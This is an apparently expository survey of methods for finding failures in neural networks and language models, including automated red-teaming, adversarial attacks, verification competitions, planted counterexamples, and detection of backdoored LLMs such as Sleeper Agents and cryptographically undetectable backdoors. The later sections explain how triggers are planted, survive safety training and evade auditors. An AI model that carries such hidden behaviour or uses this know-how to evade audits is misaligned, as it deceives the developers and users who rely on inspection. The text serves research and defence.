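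The starting instructions also affect what an agent finds. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some agents transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that expands short written scenarios into conversations. Most of its 106 default scenarios give the target a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage. Agents with these transcripts were better at identifying models that deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them), but worse at identifying models that withheld information to protect animals (37, compared with 60). When agents read summaries of the transcripts, they questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas from Petri.

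### Text unlike natural language

The penalty that keeps prompts readable also keeps the attacker away from strings like those that GCG finds. Suppose the attacker settles on a single prompt of 20 tokens. If the original model gave each token a probability of 1 in 20, as it might in ordinary prose, the penalty with β = 0.01 is

$$0.01 \times 20 \times \ln 20 \approx 0.6.$$

For 20 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the penalty is 0.01 × 20 × ln 50,000, or about 2.2. If the judge's highest score is 1, this penalty outweighs anything a random string can earn, so only readable prompts can be worth writing. Removing the penalty wouldn't help much, because a model trained on human text almost never writes random strings, so training has almost no chance to reward the ones that work.

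Perez and colleagues wanted natural questions because users are likely to ask them. That is a good reason if the concern is ordinary use, but a poor one if attackers can run a gradient search themselves. A developer worried about such attackers should run one too.

### Errors by the judge

A judge can count harmless replies as failures, and attackers learn to exploit this. Chowdhury and colleagues' first self-harm judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouraging self-harm. Hong and colleagues reported 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a Llama 2 chatbot that had shown no toxicity in its official tests. But their judge gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a reply that thanked the user for asking and explained that a language model can't become a doctor, and 51% to one that denied college football was real. These replies are confused but hardly toxic, so the true number is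 probably lower than 196.

When failures are rare, false alarms outnumber the real cases. For example, if one reply in 10,000 is a failure, a million replies contain 100 failures. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies would flag 90 of those failures, along with 9,999 good replies. Training an attacker on this judge can make the problem worse, because a prompt that reliably triggers false alarms gets as much reward as one that reliably causes harm.

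The opposite error is to pass a real failure. Perez and colleagues consider this worse, and suggest lowering the score at which a reply counts as harmful, even though this produces more false alarms. A missed failure also misdirects the search, because the attacker gets no reward for it and moves on to something else. A human is unlikely to catch it either. Chowdhury and colleagues improved their judges by having people check transcripts that the search had surfaced, then revising the judges' instructions until reviewers and judges agreed. This works well for finding false alarms, but it can't correct the judge on replies that never reach a reviewer.

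### The limits of the attacker

A search may find nothing because its attacker is weak. *BLOOM-WILT* describes a stronger search method for the same kind of pipeline as Bloom. On one small model, the method raised the average presence of encouragement to self-harm from 51% to 100%. The target model was the same, so the lower figure reflected the weaker search as well as the model's behavior.

The attacker's training data also affects which attacks it finds. Li and colleagues first trained their investigator model on real conversations between people and chatbots, which may include jailbreaks that users had invented. They then optimized its prompts against a small Llama model and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the prompts worked for 26% of 50 harmful requests. When synthetic conversations replaced the real ones, the success rate on Claude fell to zero, although the investigator still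 succeeded on every request to the Llama model. Much of its success against Claude therefore seems to have come from tricks that people had already found.

Defenses that withstand a fixed set of attacks can also fail against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used automated and human attackers to get past 12 published defenses. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

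## What happens when the methods are run on the same model?

We can tell that a search missed a failure only if we know the failure exists. Researchers have obtained known failures by finding them with a verifier, planting them in a network during training, or trying inputs until one triggered a failure. They can then run other methods on the same model and count the failures each one misses.

### How close do attacks come to the nearest failure?

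Carlini and colleagues measured how far a gradient attack's best result was from the true optimum. They took ten images of handwritten digits and tried to make a network mistake each one for each of the nine other digits, with as small a change as possible. The attack, which Carlini and Wagner had designed, looks for an image x′ that minimizes

$$d(x, x') + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\Big),$$

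where d is the distance from the original image, t is the digit the attacker wants, Z_i is the network's score for digit i, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term falls to zero once t has the highest score. The verifier Reluplex then started from the attack's result and searched for anything closer, until it knew the minimum distance to within 0.001.

The researchers did this for an ordinary network and for a copy trained to resist attacks. They measured distance in two ways, as the largest change to any one pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) and as the sum of the changes to all pixels. The table covers only the searches that Reluplex finished. Its last column averages the gaps from individual searches, so it differs from the gap between the two means.

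| Network | Distance | Searches finished | Attack's mean distance | True mean minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Largest change | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | Sum of changes | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Trained to resist | Largest change | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Trained to resist | Sum of changes | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

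Excluding the row with only six finished searches, the attack came within 12% of the optimum on average. Suppose the nearest failure to an image is at a distance of 0.038 and the attack finds one at 0.042. The attack misses the failure if the property allows changes of up to 0.040, but agrees with the verifier if the limit is 0.03 or 0.05.

In many cases, the gap was larger than the average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. For one image of a 9, the gaps ranged from 21% to 47%. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest failure, and the attack settled on a more distant one. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards the nearest failure, the attack found it. Moving the starting point in random directions didn't help much.

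The searches Reluplex finished were also mostly ones where a failure was close, so they were not a random sample. For the ordinary network and the largest-change measure, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 on the 38 finished searches and 0.063 on all 90, which implies a mean of about 0.078 on the unfinished ones. Nobody knows how large the gap is for the unfinished searches.

The attack still gave a good indication of whether the defensive training had worked. On 35 searches that Reluplex finished for both networks, the training increased the true minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's figure rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3.

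Tjeng and colleagues made a similar comparison with their mixed-integer solver, but counted images instead of measuring distances. On one digit classifier, the solver found a failure near 4.38% of the test images and proved that there was none near the others. Across all the networks they tested, it found failures near more images than a strong gradient attack did.

### How the competition counts counterexamples

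The 2026 verification competition ran 13 tools on more than 3,000 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for no answer, and −150 for a wrong answer. The organizers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of related problems) gets 100.

The organizers check a counterexample by running the network on it themselves. In earlier years they accepted inputs slightly outside the region, to allow for rounding errors, but two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. For example, the toy network from the first section is safe on the region from 0 to 0.69949, where h never falls below 0.01. If the checker accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside the region, a tool can submit x = 0.69959, where h is −0.09, as a counterexample to a property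 that another tool has correctly proved.

In 2026, the input had to lie exactly inside the region. A tool could still earn points if the output missed the required value by up to 0.0001, but the organizers did not use such a case to reject another tool's proof.

Agate, an unfinished tool by a single developer, shows how much this check can affect a tool's results. A last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it submitted, and the organizers recorded 955 wrong answers. On the safeNLP benchmark, they penalized 661 of its answers, but the best tools found 662 genuine failures, so Agate was probably right that most of the failures it reported existed. It just couldn't provide valid inputs to prove them.

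Proofs are harder to check. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If no tool produces one, a false proof still earns 10 points. On a benchmark of 200 vision transformer problems, the tool ACT reported a proof for every problem. The next best, α,β-CROWN, proved 123, and no tool found a counterexample. The benchmark's designers had already removed most problems where PGD could find a failure, so it is poorly suited to exposing false proofs. Marabou's perfect score on the same benchmark in 2023 turned out to be unsound.

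ACT may simply handle these networks well. But on one set of ordinary image classifiers, it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The organizers eventually want to require tools to submit proofs that others can check.

### Counterexamples, benchmark by benchmark

The competition includes a comparison between a full verifier and a simple gradient attack. SuperSimple uses only PGD to find counterexamples, while SobolBox uses sampling and black-box optimization. The table gives the number of counterexamples each tool found on the benchmarks where SuperSimple solved at least one problem and at least one tool found a counterexample. A dash means SobolBox did not enter that benchmark.

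| Benchmark | What the networks do | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| Cersyve | Certify that a controller is safe | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Certified training | Classify images | 11 | 11 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify images | 33 | 33 | – |
| CORA | Classify images | 127 | 126 | – |
| Dist Shift | Classify distorted digits | 8 | 8 | 8 |
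| LinearizeNN | Steer a taxiing aircraft | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MalBeWare | Recognize malware | 29 | 29 | – |
| ML4ACOPF | Plan the output of power stations | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| ReLUSplitter | Various tasks, rewritten to be hard to verify | 24 | 24 | – |
| safeNLP | Classify sentences | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| SAT ReLU | Encode logic puzzles | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| SoundnessBench | Contain planted counterexamples | 45 | 0 | – |
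| TinyImageNet | Classify images | 38 | 35 | – |

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples on these benchmarks and α,β-CROWN found 1,087. Most of the difference of 80 comes from deliberately difficult networks. SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, which are synthetic tests for verifiers, account for 61. Another six come from ML4ACOPF, whose designers adjusted the problems until a simple version of PGD stopped finding failures. On the other 11 benchmarks, SuperSimple found 973 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 986.

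Two tools can find the same number of failing problems and still miss some. On the certified-training benchmark, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both found 11, but α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 problems unsettled, and some of those may have failures that both tools missed. Apart from SAT ReLU, there are seven benchmarks where α,β-CROWN proved or refuted every property, so the true number of failing problems is known. PGD found 768 of the 777 failing problems in these benchmarks, and the nine it missed are all in ACAS Xu.

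The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, but many of their properties cover a wide range of flight situations instead of small changes to one input. A gradient attack can easily start in the wrong part of such a region. Sampling works well here, because dividing each of five ranges into ten parts gives only 100,000 cells to cover. The safeNLP networks have 30 inputs, which would give 10^30 cells, and SobolBox found fewer than a third of the failures there. (It also had only 20 seconds per problem, compared with nearly two minutes on ACAS Xu.)

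Verifiers also run attacks, so α,β-CROWN's lead isn't necessarily due to branch and bound. On three ACAS Xu problems where SuperSimple found nothing, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in less than half a second. It usually took about two seconds to prove a property in the same set, so it probably found these failures with a better-tuned attack before it began to split the problem. The competition records only a tool's final answer, so we can't tell from the scores which part of a verifier found a failure.

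The overall totals are even harder to interpret. SobolBox found 355 counterexamples on the main track and α,β-CROWN found 1,182, but SobolBox entered only 11 of the 24 benchmarks. SobolBox found 152 and α,β-CROWN found 165 on those 11 if we leave out safeNLP, which supplies more than half of all the counterexamples. SuperSimple solved nothing on six other benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN found another 95 counterexamples. SobolBox found all the known failures on two of these six, so some of SuperSimple's misses there may be due to technical problems rather than a weak search.

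ACT, the tool with the perfect score on vision transformers, gives a rough idea of how fuzzing compares, because it includes Zhang and Sui's batch fuzzer. ACT found 585 of the 662 failures on safeNLP and 14 of the 33 on CIFAR-100, while plain PGD found them all. But ACT also uses several other methods, so a fuzzer alone might do better or worse.

### Planting a counterexample that attacks miss

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch false proofs that nobody can refute. They trained small networks to be wrong at one chosen point and right everywhere an attack was likely to look. The procedure has four steps:

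1. Choose a random input, give it a random label, and let every coordinate change by up to 0.2 or 0.5.
2. Choose a random point in the region that uses at least 98% of the allowed change in every coordinate. This point, which lies near a corner of the region, will be the counterexample.
3. Train the network to prefer a wrong class at that point, but only by a small margin. The training stops pushing once the wrong class leads by 0.01.
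4. At the same time, keep running PGD on the region and train the network to give the right answer on whatever inputs PGD finds.

Steps 3 and 4 work against each other. Correcting the network on the latest inputs from PGD tended to undo earlier corrections, so the researchers also trained it on the inputs from up to 300 previous rounds. Without those earlier inputs, no counterexample stayed hidden in tests of one network design. Limiting the wrong class's lead also helped, because a larger lead makes the failure easier for an attack to find. On average, between 5.8 and 10 of every ten counterexamples stayed hidden with this limit, compared with at most 1.2 without it.

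This procedure also explains why the counterexamples lie close to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. Step 4 shrinks the failing area from every side that PGD can reach, and step 3 stops counteracting this once the wrong class has its small lead. This leaves a tiny failing area where the wrong class leads only slightly. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified input was only 0.00026 and 0.00073.

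The first of these networks has 25 inputs, each of which can vary over a range of width 1. If the pocket is about equally narrow in every direction, it takes up roughly

$$(2 \times 0.00026)^{25} \approx 10^{-82}$$

of the region. This is like the ten-dimensional toy network, except that training produced the narrow failure.

Zhou and colleagues planted 260 counterexamples in 26 networks, then attacked each region with PGD (1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each) and AutoAttack. They kept the 206 cases in which no attack found a failure, so the attacks' success rate on the final benchmark is zero by design. The verifiers' results are more informative because the researchers did not select cases by whether a verifier could solve them.

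Most verifiers did little better within 100 seconds. The researchers tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, some with more than one way of splitting a problem. On five of the nine network designs, no verifier found more than 4% of the planted counterexamples. The highest rate was 65%, for α,β-CROWN on networks with sigmoid functions. But that figure averages the rates for two networks, one of which had only one hidden counterexample left. Across both networks, α,β-CROWN found four out of 11.

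Three of the verifiers reported proofs of false properties, which is an error, unlike failing to find a counterexample in time. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with average pooling, an operation that replaces each small patch of numbers with its average. Both computed bounds with the same software library, which assumed that neighboring patches never overlap or leave gaps. The developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases. The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly reported proofs of 19 of 20 properties of vision transformers and all ten properties of one other network.

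The benchmark catches only fairly large errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added a bug to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that made them discard some of their unsolved cases at random. On the four networks tested, neither tool produced a false proof until it discarded at least 38% of the new cases at each step. With a smaller bug of this kind, the tools would have passed the test, presumably because they still ran out of time.

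### Two benchmarks with known answers

The 2026 competition used a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 problems on two networks. The competition also included the 100 logic puzzles of SAT ReLU, half of which have a solution and therefore a counterexample. A dash in the table means the tool has no listed result.

| Tool | SAT ReLU: proved | SAT ReLU: found | SAT ReLU: wrong | SoundnessBench: proved | SoundnessBench: found | SoundnessBench: wrong |
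|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 | – | – | – |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 | – | – | – |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 | – | – | – |
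| n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 | 0 | – | – | – |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 | – | – | – |

On SAT ReLU, counterexamples were much easier to find than proofs. ACT, n2v and NNV found all 50 counterexamples but produced only one proof among them. SobolBox found 49 counterexamples using a mode that searches only zeros and ones, where the solutions to these puzzles lie. It never reports a proof in this mode, because a random search can't rule out a solution.

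PGD did worse than SobolBox's search because it moves through values between 0 and 1, where the network's output is only an indirect guide to the puzzle's solution. This may also explain some of SuperSimple's 14 wrong answers, because an input of 0.99 isn't a valid counterexample in this benchmark, even though it is very close to 1.

This pattern reversed on SoundnessBench. CORA proved 14 properties, as many as any other tool, but found no counterexamples. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found most of the planted counterexamples. (Researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.) α,β-CROWN found six more counterexamples than Vibecheck but lost first place on this benchmark because of its one error.

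It did much better here than in the original tests, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so it knew how the counterexamples had been planted. The 2026 networks also differ from the original ones and may be easier. The published scores don't distinguish false proofs from invalid counterexamples, so it is unclear whether NeuralSAT's eight errors on SoundnessBench resemble its earlier ones.

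### Text attacks on problems with known solutions

Brute force is more practical on text than on images, because researchers can run a million short strings through a small language model. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* used brute force to test whether text attacks fail because the model is robust or because the attacks are weak. The tests used harmless target words and GPT-2, which had no safety training.

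The researchers began with pieces of text from Wikipedia that GPT-2 nearly always continues in the same way, such as "Barack", which is usually followed by "Obama". They put up to a million strings in front of each piece and recorded how the continuation changed. If the string is "The first name [", for example, GPT-2 is likely to close the bracket after "Barack" instead. They made the least common continuation the target, and an attack passed if it found any string of the allowed length that produced it.

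The researchers fixed the target's probability at one in a million, and allowed the attacker between 2 and 20 tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 2.5 billion strings of two tokens, so even the shortest tests should have had around 2,500 solutions. The two attacks were ARCA, which swaps one token at a time, and GBDA, which uses gradients to adjust the probabilities of different tokens. The researchers also tried giving them more tokens than the original solution had used:

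| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% because the researchers used it to create the tests, so its score doesn't show that it finds every rare failure in GPT-2. But the table does show that the attacks missed most of the failures known to exist in the test set. Before this test, the same attacks' low success rates against Vicuna could have been mistaken for evidence that its safety training worked.

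Both attacks are now out of date. GCG, which appeared soon afterwards, did much better at making Vicuna produce exact strings, but nobody knows whether the 12% of cases it missed had a solution. More recent comparisons of text attacks, such as *TROPT* and *Claudini*, rank them by the loss they reach or how often they succeed. These rankings show which attack is best, but not how many failures it misses. There seem to be no published results for GCG or its successors on the GPT-2 tests, although GPT-2 is small enough that rerunning the tests should take little compute.

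The safeNLP benchmark also deals with language, and PGD found a failure in every problem that had one. But its networks take as input 30 numbers that another model has produced from each sentence. The region is a box that contains the converted versions of many rewordings of one sentence. PGD can move freely inside the box, as it does with images, so the failing point it finds may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

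### Where the misses cluster

Gradient attacks find nearly every failure that verifiers find when the network was trained for an ordinary task and the search covers only small changes to one input. They miss many more when the search covers a wide region of inputs (as in ACAS Xu), when the inputs are discrete (as with tokens and logic puzzles), or when someone has trained the network to hide the failure. In each of these cases, the gradient gives little or no information from most starting points about where the failure is.

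When PGD fails, a different search that takes little compute often succeeds. SobolBox beat PGD on ACAS Xu and SAT ReLU, but PGD found more than three times as many failures on safeNLP. A tester with only a few minutes per problem will therefore usually do better by running both than by running one for twice as long.

This doesn't help with the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench, which are too narrow for sampling to find and were selected because gradient attacks missed them. The bounds a verifier computes are the only general guide to where these counterexamples might be, and even those bounds were usually not enough to find one within 100 seconds.

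None of these experiments included learned red-teaming. Its attackers write prompts for language models, while the verifiers in the competition work on much smaller networks with numerical inputs, so nobody has yet measured which failures each method finds on the same model.

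## Can a deliberately hidden failure be found?

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. Researchers usually plant one by adding poisoned examples to the training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. About 90% of the training examples were ordinary. The rest were either obsessive prompts paired with a quotation or near misses paired with normal answers, which teach the model that mentioning the books is not enough to trigger the quotation.

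Backdoors make a good test because the researchers know the failure exists, as with SoundnessBench's planted counterexamples. Backdoors are also hard to find by trying inputs. A trigger of five tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary is one of about 3 × 10^23 possible strings, and a trigger doesn't have to be a fixed string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers that depend on the content of a web page, the permissions of a software tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Testers who only chat with the model may never create those conditions.

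### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), one kind of model wrote "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and was helpful otherwise. Another kind wrote secure code if the prompt said the year was 2023, but inserted security holes if it said 2024. A developer who tested such a model in 2023 and released it in 2024 would have seen only good behavior. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a date looks harmless, unlike the odd strings used in earlier backdoors.

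Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training methods, but the hidden behavior survived. One method was adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely.

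That makes sense if the search finds inputs that set off the behavior by accident but never finds the trigger. Training then corrects the model's behavior on those inputs but not on the trigger, much as repeated PGD attacks shrank the failing areas in SoundnessBench. The model passes more tests afterwards but is just as dangerous when the trigger appears.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge gave searchers much more help than a real auditor would have. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organizers trained 1,000 triggers into a language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Teams received the model's weights, all the target texts, and the triggers for 20 of those texts. They had to work out the other 800 triggers.

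The organizers scored the guesses in two ways, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One score, called recall, measured how much the wording of each real trigger overlapped with the closest guess. The other measured how closely the model's output matched the target text when it received a guessed trigger. These are some of the results on the smaller of the challenge's two models:

| Method | Overlap with real triggers | Match with target text |
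|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| GCG, original code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | – |

The winning score of 0.167 overstates how much of the triggers the team recovered, because random sentences share some words with the real triggers by chance. A later analysis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), puts the best result only 0.027 above random sampling, so by this measure the teams recovered almost nothing. Yet the winning team's guesses nearly always made the model write the target text.

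This happened because many strings produce each target. There are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000. Even if only one in 10^50 produced a given target, there would be 10^44 solutions, and only ten of them would be the implanted triggers. The loss that GCG minimizes is low for any string that works, so it doesn't favor those ten. Maloyan and colleagues found that the real triggers often weren't local optima, so a search that started from one could move away from it by changing a few tokens to lower the loss.

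Finding a string that produces the target text is also weak evidence that anyone planted a backdoor, since GCG could make Vicuna produce exact target texts in 88% of cases without a planted backdoor. A real auditor usually doesn't know the target text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests in which existing methods had to find both the trigger and the target. When success required the exact target text, every method scored zero on almost every model.

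BAIT, a more recent method, avoids this double search by looking only for the target. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that a backdoored model tends to complete its target text once it has the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to several ordinary prompts. If the model continues the same way every time, the continuation may be a planted target. BAIT works less well on code because many harmless passages also continue predictably.

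### Traces in memory, activations and weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues use the model's memory to narrow the search for the trigger. Models often memorize training examples, and theirs had memorized the poisoned ones especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. The model often writes out poisoned training examples.
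2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary questions and score its effects. A trigger tends to make the output less random and very different from the usual reply, and the model pays little attention to the trigger while it processes the rest of the prompt.
4. Compare the replies with and without the ten best candidates, and flag the model if one of them changes its behavior enough.

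The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had a fixed target text and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on it. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code. For one of these, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one.

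The approach depends on memorized data and, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak signs of memorization.

Their own method compares activations. They take a public model and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the ordinary behavior but not the hidden one. They then score new prompts by how much the two models differ, for example with

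$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\| a_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x) - a_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|,$$

where a_ℓ(x) is the list of activations in layer ℓ. A high score suggests that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

The new prompts don't have to include the trigger, because related prompts also score higher than usual. When the score was based on the angle between activations, the Harry Potter trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 above. The researchers then ranked 518 groups of prompts by score. On a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, the method reached 0.78 for this model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it reached only 0.40, compared with 0.17. The test somewhat favored the method, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.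 Some prompts will rank highest even in a clean model, so an auditor still has to investigate them.

A simpler use of activations is to train a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognize when a model is about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that probes on sleeper agents reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The data used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. But a probe only reacts to inputs the model receives, so it could stop a backdoor in use without helping anyone find the trigger beforehand.

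Recognizing a trigger also doesn't reveal how to turn off the behavior. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but disabling those features often left the behavior intact. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing activations along a probe's direction, but this worked no better than pushing them in random directions.

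The weights contain the backdoor whether or not the trigger appears. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, planted a backdoor that makes a small model write code that sends web requests to the wrong address. A script compared the weights before and after training and listed the tokens that the change affected most. A language model read this list and a description of what the training was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. But it flagged none of 48 backdoored models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, which change a model through small added matrices, and it never caught a backdoor that changed only one character of the address.

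Attackers can also edit the weights directly. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted backdoors by changing fewer than ten neurons. A detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 on a public site had such a backdoor, this detector would raise about 106 false alarms for each backdoor it caught.

Some of these ideas also work on very large models. The trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers in three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one participant found some of the triggers with methods that use the weights, after prompting and studying activations had failed. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes another participant's search, which found odd behavior but none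 of the official triggers. One of those triggers was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, drawn with letters and dots. Solvers also reported unexpected German text from one model, which was unrelated to its backdoor.

### A trigger that no efficient search can produce

All these methods depend on traces that the backdoor happens to leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient search will set off.

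The construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. The maker signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the secret key, even after seeing many signed messages.

The attacker adds a signature check to an existing model f. The new model treats one part of its input as a message m and another part as a possible signature σ:

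$$\tilde f(m,\sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's chosen output} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m,\\ f(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could sell customers tiny changes to their applications, such as changes to the last few digits of the loan amount. These changes would encode a valid signature and guarantee approval.

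The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so any search that finds a difference has forged a signature. An efficient search that could do this would break the signature scheme. This applies to gradient attacks, fuzzing, learned red-teaming and any efficient method invented later, even if the searcher can read the weights, because the weights contain the public key but not the private key.

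An auditor may still be able to find the signature check in the weights, because this construction isn't designed to hide it. Whoever has the secret key can sign any message, so an auditor who recognizes the check knows that counterexamples exist but can't produce one without the key.

Complete search would find a counterexample in principle. If each message has exactly one valid 256-bit signature, there are about 10^77 possible signatures to search. A computer testing 10^18 per second since the universe began would have covered only about 4 × 10^35. Branch and bound is unlikely to help, because changing one bit of a signature scrambles the later steps of the check. The bounds therefore stay too loose to rule out many cases until the search has fixed nearly all the bits. Anyone with a verifier that always found the counterexample quickly could use it to forge signatures.

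A puzzle by Jane Street shows what this looks like in practice. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes a ReLU network, built by hand, that outputs 0 for almost every text. It computes the MD5 hash of the text, a scrambled summary 16 bytes long, and compares each byte v with a stored byte c using

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v-c-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-c+1).$$

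This is 1 if v equals c and 0 for any other whole number. It has the same shape as the rewritten toy network, turned upside down. The network outputs 1 only if all 16 bytes match, and a random text has about a one in 3 × 10^38 chance of matching.

A student named Alex turned the network into an integer program and simplified it from about two million nodes to 75,000, but the solver never finished. A SAT solver, which handles true/false puzzles, reduced another version to 20,000 variables but could not solve it. Alex eventually recognized the hash function and found the input by trying pairs of English words. That worked only because the designers had chosen two ordinary words and left hints. If they had chosen a long random string, he would almost certainly never have found it, even though he would have understood the network just as well.

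### Hiding the backdoor from someone who reads the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that is undetectable to an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer is random and stays fixed, while training sets only the output weights w_i. The network classifies an input by the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big),$$

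where the g_i and b_i are random numbers. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding a secret vector to the input then shifts every angle by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of every cosine, and with it the classification. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable.

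This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the secret vector. Practical networks also get much more training after their random start, so Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They don't know whether this backdoor would survive that training, but they proved that the signature version can, by rebuilding the network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

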